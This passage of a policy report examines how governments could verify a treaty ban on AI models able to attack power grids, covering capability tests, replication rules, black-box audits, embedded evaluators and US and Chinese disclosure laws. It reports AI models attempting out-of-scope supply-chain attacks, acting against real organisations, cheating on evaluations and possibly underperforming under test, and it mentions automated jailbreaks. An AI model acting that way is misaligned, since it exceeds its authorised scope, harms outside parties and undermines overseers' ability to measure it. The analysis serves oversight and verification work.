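Two honest measurements of the same model can also differ by months. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months older, while CAISI's put it level with one about eight months older. Both sets of scores could be correct, since DeepSeek reported different tests. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that are not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's results show the gap between the countries widening, whereas an independent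 index shows it roughly steady. UK AISI tracks a different gap, between the hacking abilities of open and closed models, and found it narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

A treaty with a fixed limit wouldn't need to resolve that dispute. The best closed models are improving quickly too. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security than the one Kimi K3 attacked, and no attack route had been planted in it. UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If open models kept trailing by 4 to 7 months, one could match these results during 2027. However, UK AISI had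 warned in July that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat their recent jumps.

Chinese testing has produced less public evidence about capability. The assessment of 15 coding models by China's CAICT covered misuse, but a model could score well on misuse by refusing requests it was able to carry out. Under a capability ban, inspectors would need to repeat the assessment after training the models not to refuse.

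Z.ai has also tested its own models. In August it said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the company also kept a public list of flaws the model had found, but later removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Colville adds that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. Foreign governments can at least run their own tests on the models these developers publish.

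### Abilities that depend on added tools

Two Chinese open models matched or beat all five closed models from the American companies Google, xAI and OpenAI in a November 2026 test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The Israeli security company A Security had each model run four cooperating agents, which searched specially built web applications for planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws per run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs.

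This doesn't contradict the government tests, which used other models and harder tasks. But A Security's system supplied the leads and divided up the work, so the scores measure both the system and the model. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, describes a related effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a weaker hacker than the open model GLM-5.1, but it approaches problems differently, so the two together can do more than either alone. The pair could therefore cross a treaty's limit even if neither developer had published a model that crossed it alone.

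Counting whatever a model can do with any amount of help would put almost every developer in breach, because enough extra training can make a weak model strong. But counting only what the model does as released would be too lenient, since an army could keep its training data and tools in a separate file and add them when it wanted to attack.

A treaty could instead count a model as having the ability if testers could bring it out with an agreed set of tools and a limited amount of extra training. The limit might be 10²² FLOP, the size of run that inspectors might fail to notice. The treaty would also have to limit the computing power a model can use during the test, because UK AISI has found that using more changes the measured capability. In its work on open models, UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a short task and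 100 million for a simulated network attack.

Testers should also give the same tools and training to an older model that everyone agrees is below the limit. If the older model takes down the replica grid too, the attack depends mostly on the tools and training, and banning the new model would achieve little.

Combinations of models are harder to handle. Testers could try each new model alongside those already public and hold its developer responsible for what they can do together. This would be workable, but it could penalise a company for publishing a fairly modest model that happened to complement somebody else's.

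### Versions the developer keeps

If testers find a banned ability in published weights, they know the developer has it too. If they find nothing, the developer may still have removed hacking skills before release and kept the original model.

If Z.ai's safety work during the two-week delay changed GLM-5.3's weights, the company would have had at least two versions of the model. Foreign testers can download the later version, but they can't learn from it what the earlier one could do or whether Z.ai gave anyone else a copy of that earlier version.

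Wallace and colleagues sensibly didn't release the weights they had retrained for the gpt-oss study, so OpenAI had a private model that was better at dangerous biology than the one the public could download. If a treaty banned holding such a model, a worst-case test could put the tester in breach. The treaty would need an exemption for testing, with rules on who may do it, how they guard the weights and when they delete them. Without those rules, an army could claim that its own model for attacking power grids was built for a safety test.

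Tests run before release may also cover a different version of the model from the one released. UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the release followed. If Moonshot altered the model between the tests and the release, the July scores don't apply to the files that people downloaded. UK AISI rightly planned to test Kimi K3 again after release. OpenAI's study had a similar limitation because it started from a near-final version of gpt-oss.

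Developers could register a checksum for every major version of a model, published or not, so that inspectors would know which version they were testing. But a dishonest developer could leave its most dangerous version off the register. Inspectors would then have to rely on training records and chip counts instead.

### Techniques that arrive after release

A model's weights don't change after release, but the methods for testing them improve. Wallace and colleagues thought that a model's hacking scores could rise with more elaborate tools for keeping track of a long task and dividing up the work. Anyone can now try such tools on the same gpt-oss files. A model could also pass a test because dangerous material was removed from its training data, then fail after someone fine-tuned it. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that removing such material was effective for open protein models, but not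 necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

Suppose a company publishes a model in 2027 after it passes every agreed test, and in 2029 a university discovers a method that gets the model to shut down the replica grid. It would be unfair to punish the company for failing to use a method that nobody had in 2027. A treaty could judge the company by the tests available at release and still ban the model from 2029, so that websites had to stop distributing it.

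New test methods may reveal banned abilities in old models, and open developers would be exposed to this risk for longer. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a new method reveals a banned ability in a given model. A published model that people can still download after ten years would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing a test in that time. For a closed developer that deletes its model after two years, the chance would be about 10 per cent. So even if inspectors could test all models equally well, a ban could burden open developers somewhat more, unless it protects developers whose models passed the tests available at the time.

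### Fifty teams and a false alarm

Publishing a model lets many teams test it, which makes a real breach harder to miss but also produces more mistakes. A team might build a faulty replica grid that fails on its own, or test the wrong files. The model might also cheat. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Wallace and colleagues blocked websites where gpt-oss could have looked up the answers.

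Suppose 50 teams test a harmless model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a breach. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If a treaty treated any single report as proof of a breach, most harmless models tested by this many teams would be wrongly found in breach.

Replication rules would require other teams to confirm a report before anyone acted on it. The table compares some possible rules, assuming that each confirming team also has a 2 per cent chance of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of reproducing a real finding.

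| Who has to confirm the first report | Chance of wrongly condemning a harmless model | Chance of upholding a real finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64% | 100% |
| One other team | 2% | 80% |
| Both of two other teams | 0.04% | 64% |
| At least two of three other teams | 0.1% | 90% |

The last rule looks best on these numbers. It cuts false alarms to about one harmless model in 850 and loses only a tenth of the real findings.

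The confirming teams would have to make enough attempts that they are unlikely to miss a real capability by chance. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network is 1 in 10, a team that tries ten times has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no success. With 16 attempts, that falls to about 19 per cent. The extra runs are affordable for a model of this kind. UK AISI estimated that one full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 16 would cost about $740, not counting the staff and the simulated network.

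They would also have to use the first team's method before trying their own. If the university shuts down the replica grid with a new technique, 49 failures by teams using older techniques don't refute its result. Three failures by teams that followed the university's instructions exactly, with enough attempts, would be strong evidence against it.

However, teams that run the same test can all make the same mistake. If the replica grid has a fault that lets any model switch off the power, every confirming team will report a success, so the 2 per cent errors are not independent. At least one team should therefore build its own replica, and all teams should read the logs to see how the model succeeded. They should also register their tests and pass marks beforehand, as CAISI did with its choice of tests, so that nobody can run many tests and report only the alarming one.

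Confirming a report takes time, and people would keep downloading the model in the meantime. If websites suspended downloads at the first report, they would interrupt almost two-thirds of harmless releases. The teams could instead test the model before publication, during a delay like the one Z.ai imposed on GLM-5.3, but the developer would then have to give foreign testers access to weights that were still secret.

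## What testing a closed model through its public interface can and cannot prove

A foreign government could start checking a closed model for a banned capability without asking permission if the developer offers the model to the public, since anyone with an account can send it requests. If the model successfully attacked a replica power grid in a test, that would prove a breach of the ban. But the government would learn almost nothing from a refusal about what the developer could do with the model's safeguards off.

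### The debate over black-box audits

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as an undiscovered jailbreak or a secret trigger phrase. In 2021 Google told European legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as comparing inputs with outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and argue for more access.

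The choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them correctly while leaving the underlying fault in place. A model that withstands attacks by testers who can inspect its internal workings has passed a harder test. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to state what access they had, so readers can judge how much a clean result proves.

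Cen and Alur defend black-box tests partly because the tests don't depend on how a model works, so an auditor can run the same one on every company's model and easily repeat it whenever a developer changes something. They add that auditors often don't need full access to the training process.

An American government test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, gives them some support. CAISI's testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other parts of the product blocked them. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, the testers could take control of the computers it was using in about half of their attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The weakness lay partly in the software around the model, so a test of the weights alone would probably have missed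 it. (OpenAI had given CAISI early access, which helped its testers understand the product.)

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, and Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful. Black-box tests suit rules about how a product behaves, such as New York City's hiring law or a behaviour ban. For a capability ban, Casper and colleagues have the better argument, which is that black-box access is insufficient.

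In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated way to generate "universal" jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a skilled outsider can sometimes get past refusals. Some testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which reveals more than the answer alone. But the chain of thought may become less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the company's previous model and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

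### Where outside testing fails

Refusals are the most obvious problem, and the problem gets worse as safeguards improve. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, and the public product adds filters on top of the model's own refusals. This protects the public, but it also means outsiders learn the least about developers with the strongest safeguards.

Outsiders also can't freely retrain a closed model. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can try to train away its refusals, as OpenAI did in its worst-case study, but only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, can try this with Astra.

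A government tester who sends hundreds of requests about power grids can look much like the criminals a developer is trying to keep out. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from users it flags as high risk, so the tester may be testing a more restricted product than other customers get. The developer can also close the tester's account, and governments can cut off access, as the US government did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

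Some models have no public interface. OpenAI keeps certain models for internal use, and the army's model for attacking power grids would be even harder to access. A model may also perform below its real ability during a test.

### When the developer changes the model

Developers of closed models often change what they serve, usually for good reasons, as when OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update. These changes also make earlier test results out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 75 days after the one for Astra. A government that spent three months testing Astra might finish after its successor had arrived.

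A dishonest developer could send the tester's requests to a weaker model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

Testers can look for such a switch by putting a fixed set of harmless questions to the model at intervals, from several accounts. In an invented example, if the model's score fell from 60 to 50 per cent, about 190 questions in each round would be enough for the drop to exceed the usual 95 per cent margin of error, while a fall to 58 per cent would require about 4,600. A careful developer could therefore hide a small change. It could also remove hacking skills without changing the answers to harmless questions.

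Testers who detect a change in a closed model can't tell what changed, because they have no reference copy. When a hosting company serves an open-weight model, anyone can run the published files on the same questions and compare the answers. With a closed model, testers can only compare answers from different days or accounts. If the developer has served everyone a weakened version from the start, testers will find no difference.

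Replacing a model can also undermine proof of a breach. Suppose a university records a closed model shutting down the replica grid, and the developer blocks the method overnight. Other teams can't reproduce the result, so the developer can call the recording a forgery. To prevent this, the university could have teams in other countries repeat the attack before announcing the result. A treaty could also require developers to keep every version they have served and to sign each reply digitally. The signature would prove that the developer sent the reply, but not which weights produced it, unless it came from trusted hardware like that proposed for confidential tests.

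### What 300 failures prove

The limit of about 3 per cent after 100 failed attempts comes from a general formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 failures, the limit is about 1 per cent.

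| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the true success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts, if the true rate is at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column shows why 300 failures may not be enough. A general who can make 100 attempts on a power grid needs only one to work. OpenAI uses a similar standard in one of its jailbreak tests, which a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks.

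Lowering the limit quickly becomes expensive. In UK AISI's hardest hacking test, the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 3,000 about $500,000. The developer may also close an outsider's account before then. If it does so after 20 failures, the limit is still about 14 per cent.

The attempts also have to be independent. If a tester tries 60 prompts five times each, and the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the 300 failures count as only 60, and the limit rises to about 5 per cent.

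Even if the attempts are perfectly independent, the limit applies only to the kind of attempt the tester made. The calculation treats the 300 attempts as a random sample from some larger group, such as short requests typed into a chat page by someone without special tools. It gives no estimate of how often the model would succeed with hacking tools, 15 hours to work or its filters switched off, because the sample contained no such attempts. OpenAI made a similar point about its own alignment tests on 9 September, when it revised Astra's system card to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

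### GPT-6 Astra with and without its safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. An outsider who sent it 300 such requests and had all of them refused could correctly conclude that requests of that kind succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

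UK AISI had much better access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, and read the model's full chain of thought.

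Testers gave Astra simulated hacking challenges to see whether it would attack outsiders without being told to. In these challenges, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attempted a supply-chain attack in 29 per cent of runs, trying to put malicious code into an outside open-source project to help it reach its target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one in 6 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios.

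The chain of thought showed that Astra sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of bounds. A tester who saw only its actions might have attributed them to a misunderstanding. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early tests, Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the testers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the number fell to 4 of 49. The 3/n limit would be just as sensitive to a change in the instructions.

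Souly and colleagues say Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real, which may have contributed to the attacks. They also think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they saw. The results are more relevant to a behaviour ban than to a capability ban, because they show what Astra tried to do. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so a successful simulated attack doesn't prove that the code would work on real software.

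The institute's hardest simulated network gave a more direct measure of ability, again with the safeguards off (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The same kind of calculation as before, applied to successes, puts GPT-6 Astra's true success rate at 76 per cent or more.

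The outsider's upper limit of 1 per cent and UK AISI's lower limit of 76 per cent can both be right. The outsider measured how often the public product helps someone who asks for an attack. UK AISI measured how often the model, with its safeguards off, can break into one particular network, which is the kind of figure a capability ban depends on.

The 76 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often Astra would defeat a well-staffed power company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router setting let the models reach protected services they should have had to break into first. The network was also small, with no real users and no human defenders responding to the attack.

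Other evidence supports this. OpenAI says Astra built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that success on its easy challenges, which used current commercial software and hardware, rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra. But the strongest public evidence comes from OpenAI and from a government institute that could test the model without its safeguards.

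Developers have a safety reason to be careful about granting such access. In an earlier evaluation, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, but two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. OpenAI could reasonably cite this evaluation if a less experienced foreign laboratory asked for a model without safeguards.

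### A closed Qwen and a closed GPT

Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but keeps its top one closed. How much a foreign tester could prove about that model from an ordinary account depends mostly on how often it refuses requests. Kimi K3 completed its one full attack on a simulated network before Moonshot released the weights, so UK AISI and CAISI presumably accessed the model through an interface. If Alibaba's closed model complied as readily, a tester could prove a breach of the ban without the company's help.

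If the closed model refused, the tester could retrain the best published Qwen model and have it attack the replica grid. Cen and Alur suggest using related open models in this way to fill gaps in black-box evidence. If the retrained model succeeded, Alibaba would hold a model with the banned ability, because it has the same weights. If the retrained model failed, the tester could compare the open and closed models on harmless work that neither refuses, such as repairing a faulty network. A large lead for the closed model would be grounds for suspicion, but not proof that it could attack a grid.

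The same approach would have worked badly for OpenAI, because its open model gpt-oss is far worse at hacking than Astra. Related published models are useful only if they are recent and fairly close in ability to the closed model.

A Chinese tester would have learned more from OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "Critical". A company might exaggerate its model's power to impress customers, but this rating also committed OpenAI to costly safeguards, so it is fairly credible. A denial would be harder to believe. If OpenAI said that its next model couldn't attack power grids, Beijing could not confirm it through a chat page, and Washington could not confirm a similar claim from Alibaba. Testing from outside might let either government prove that a closed model breaks the ban, but not that it complies.

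### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers can voluntarily give outsiders deeper access to their systems. OpenAI has done so under agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further with "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

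The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports, and Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions.

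Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by mid-October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms of these agreements, and the table compares some of them with Anthropic's.

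| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
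| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and selected unreleased models, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the September promise, while OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of it. As thezvi points out, they are brief pilots that restrict whom the evaluators can talk to, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still considers the partners credible and the work worthwhile.

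Evaluators' financial ties to AI developers are another concern. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

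This kind of access could overcome most of the limits of a public interface. Evaluators can study models that the public never sees and, if the company agrees, test them without filters or retrain them. So far, most embedded work has examined alignment, such as whether a model works against its developer's intentions and whether monitoring would catch it. SecureBio's review is closer to what a capability ban needs, but it covers one chapter of a report, and SecureBio can't publish it freely.

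These arrangements also depend on trust between the company and the evaluators it has chosen. Beijing would have to accept the findings of organisations picked by American companies. A treaty could let each government nominate evaluators for the other country's companies, but Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR and would probably show a Chinese nominee much less.

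## What American and Chinese rules make AI developers disclose

A government that can't put its own evaluators inside a foreign company can still read what the company publishes. The United States and China both require AI developers to report on their models. A report helps a rival government enforce a ban on an AI capability only if it covers that capability and the rival can read it. It helps much more if the rival can also check that it is accurate.

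### Three American state laws

Most compulsory disclosure in the United States comes from state laws. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that there was still no comprehensive federal law. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, in the version printed by the New York State Senate (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but some of its duties don't start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

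The three laws share most of their wording and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk" and how it responds. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Most large American developers already include this material in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and a system card satisfies the laws.

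A developer with less revenue only has to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore release a model able to attack power grids without saying anything about hacking.

The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which is close to the red line on cyberattacks that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. But the attack has to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could only black out small towns might not meet that threshold. The assessments also concern risk, so a company could report a low risk because its filters work well, even if its model would breach a ban on the capability itself.

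California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" setting its danger thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording may lead companies to state more clearly which test results would mean a model is too dangerous, as METR wanted OpenAI to do. But neither state requires a company to specify a cutoff.

These duties apply equally to open and closed developers because publishing weights counts as deploying a model. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to hold developers accountable.

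### What goes only to state officials

Some of the information most relevant to a capability ban never reaches the public. Usually every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois have similar rules, and all three states exempt these summaries from their public-records laws. A foreign government therefore can't use them to find out about a model that never leaves the company.

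Reports of serious incidents are confidential too. Developers have 15 days to file them in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The states will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The definition of a serious incident is also narrow. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that their models evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. If nobody is hurt and the damage isn't catastrophic, such an attack counts as a serious incident only if the model deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The companies may well have disclosed more than the state laws would have required.

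Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company whose model was very good at attacking power grids could plausibly justify removing the results a foreign reader would most want to see.

The penalties are small. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the state attorney general can bring the case, so a foreign government could not. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue. In the earlier model of detection and penalty, a company that lied to keep a capability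 worth $2 million would still profit after a first fine, even if it were certain to be caught, unless other laws or angry customers added to its losses.

Illinois goes furthest in checking companies' disclosures. It is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets the developer forbid note-taking and restrict reading to its premises. Apart from the audit fee, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

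The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the disclosure law and followed its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. From 2028, a reader in Beijing could learn whether an American company ran the tests it promised, but might have little evidence of whether the tests were any good.

These state laws may also not last. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).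 Congress hasn't passed either version, but a treaty partner that relied on state disclosure laws would have no guarantee that Congress wouldn't override them.

### What American companies disclose voluntarily

Many system cards contain more than the states require. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports jailbreak tests and comparisons with older models. Companies choose which of these extra tests to run and how much to report about them.

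Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Foreigners see only the findings CAISI or the company decides to publish, and CAISI no longer publishes its research. Even Congress has had trouble finding out how the newer federal review works. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House in September to release the rules so that legislators could use them when drafting their own.

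The White House accord of September 2026 produces even less public evidence. Its six signatories promised audits, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) send the auditors' reports to a committee of the company's board, and none requires the company to publish anything.

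### What Chinese developers report to the government

China's main rules on generative AI are the interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued in 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, such services include the main chatbots.

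The CAC publishes lists of the hundreds of services it has registered, with each one's name, company, region and date. The public part of an algorithm's registration also briefly describes the algorithm's purpose and roughly how it works, but the government doesn't publish the company's detailed self-assessment. Officials can also require a company to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The CAC can therefore learn details of how a company built its model that American state laws don't require anyone to report.

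Özcan and colleagues point out that China's measures apply to both open and closed models but concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a company that kept a dangerous model in its own laboratory would have no duty to register it. California's law is stricter in this respect because it requires large developers to report on such models, although the public can't read the reports in either place.

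The security assessment is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to check, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. It requires at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. A chatbot can pass by refusing to answer, so even a complete assessment that China shared with the United States might contain very little about the model's hacking ability.

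Chinese officials have acknowledged these dangers. The same 2024 document warned companies about models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and about the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. But it set no tests for these risks. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, covers cyberattacks and loss of control in more detail, but it is voluntary guidance.

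China may add more rules. In 2025 the CAC urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, according to Loke and Casper in The Wire China. Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that it was speeding up new safety standards. China's standards body has also begun drafting rules on how companies release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Foreign governments would learn much more if these rules required companies to publish tests of dangerous capabilities. If the results went only to officials, the rules might make Chinese models safer but would give outsiders no new evidence. The Commerce Ministry's proposed export controls would presumably add more filings that only officials see.

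### What Chinese companies publish

Chinese developers often publish detailed technical reports with their open models. From DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, for example, an outsider can estimate how much computation the training took. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text.

V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the American states' threshold, so none of the three laws would have required DeepSeek to report on V3 even if DeepSeek were an American company.

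American system cards for closed models usually leave out such figures, and the state laws don't require them. Chinese technical reports, however, have tended to contain less about dangerous capabilities. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 covered mostly design, training and benchmark scores. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 that year included safety tests, but they mainly measured how often the model gave harmful answers. DeepSeek added safety tests when it published its R1 work in Nature.

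A model's published files can reveal facts that the developer's announcement leaves out and a registration list would not show, such as which model it was built on. Homeland Security Newswire reports that people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a large Japanese model that the country's government helped to fund, found that it was built on DeepSeek V3.

But no Chinese rule described here requires a company to publish its models' weights. Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing its weights, according to Ding and Anderson.

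### How the two systems compare

The table covers what civilian developers have to disclose, or choose to.

| Instrument | Who reports | What | To whom | What a foreigner can read and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk assessments, internal-use risks, serious incidents | The public for the first two, state officials for the rest | Can read the public part, but can't confirm it without access to the model |
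| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | The same | The same, plus the developer's main owners | The same, with ownership filed with the state | As in California, plus a list of developers that have filed |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The same | The same as New York, plus an annual audit of compliance | The public and the state, with redactions | Can read the redacted audit, but not the auditor's evidence |
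| Voluntary material in system cards | Companies that choose to | Capability ratings, extra tests, safeguards | The public | Can read it all, but can repeat only tests that work through the public product |
| CAISI agreements | Companies that sign | Access to new models for testing | CAISI | Only findings that CAISI or the company publishes |
| White House accord | Six companies | Audits of internal controls | A committee of the company's board | The text of the accord |
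| CAC registration | Public services in mainland China that could influence opinion | Company, purpose, algorithm, self-assessment | The CAC | Names, dates and short descriptions |
| Chinese security assessment | The same | Mostly content | The CAC | The testing standard, but not the results |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody has to | Advice on risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control | Nobody | The framework itself |
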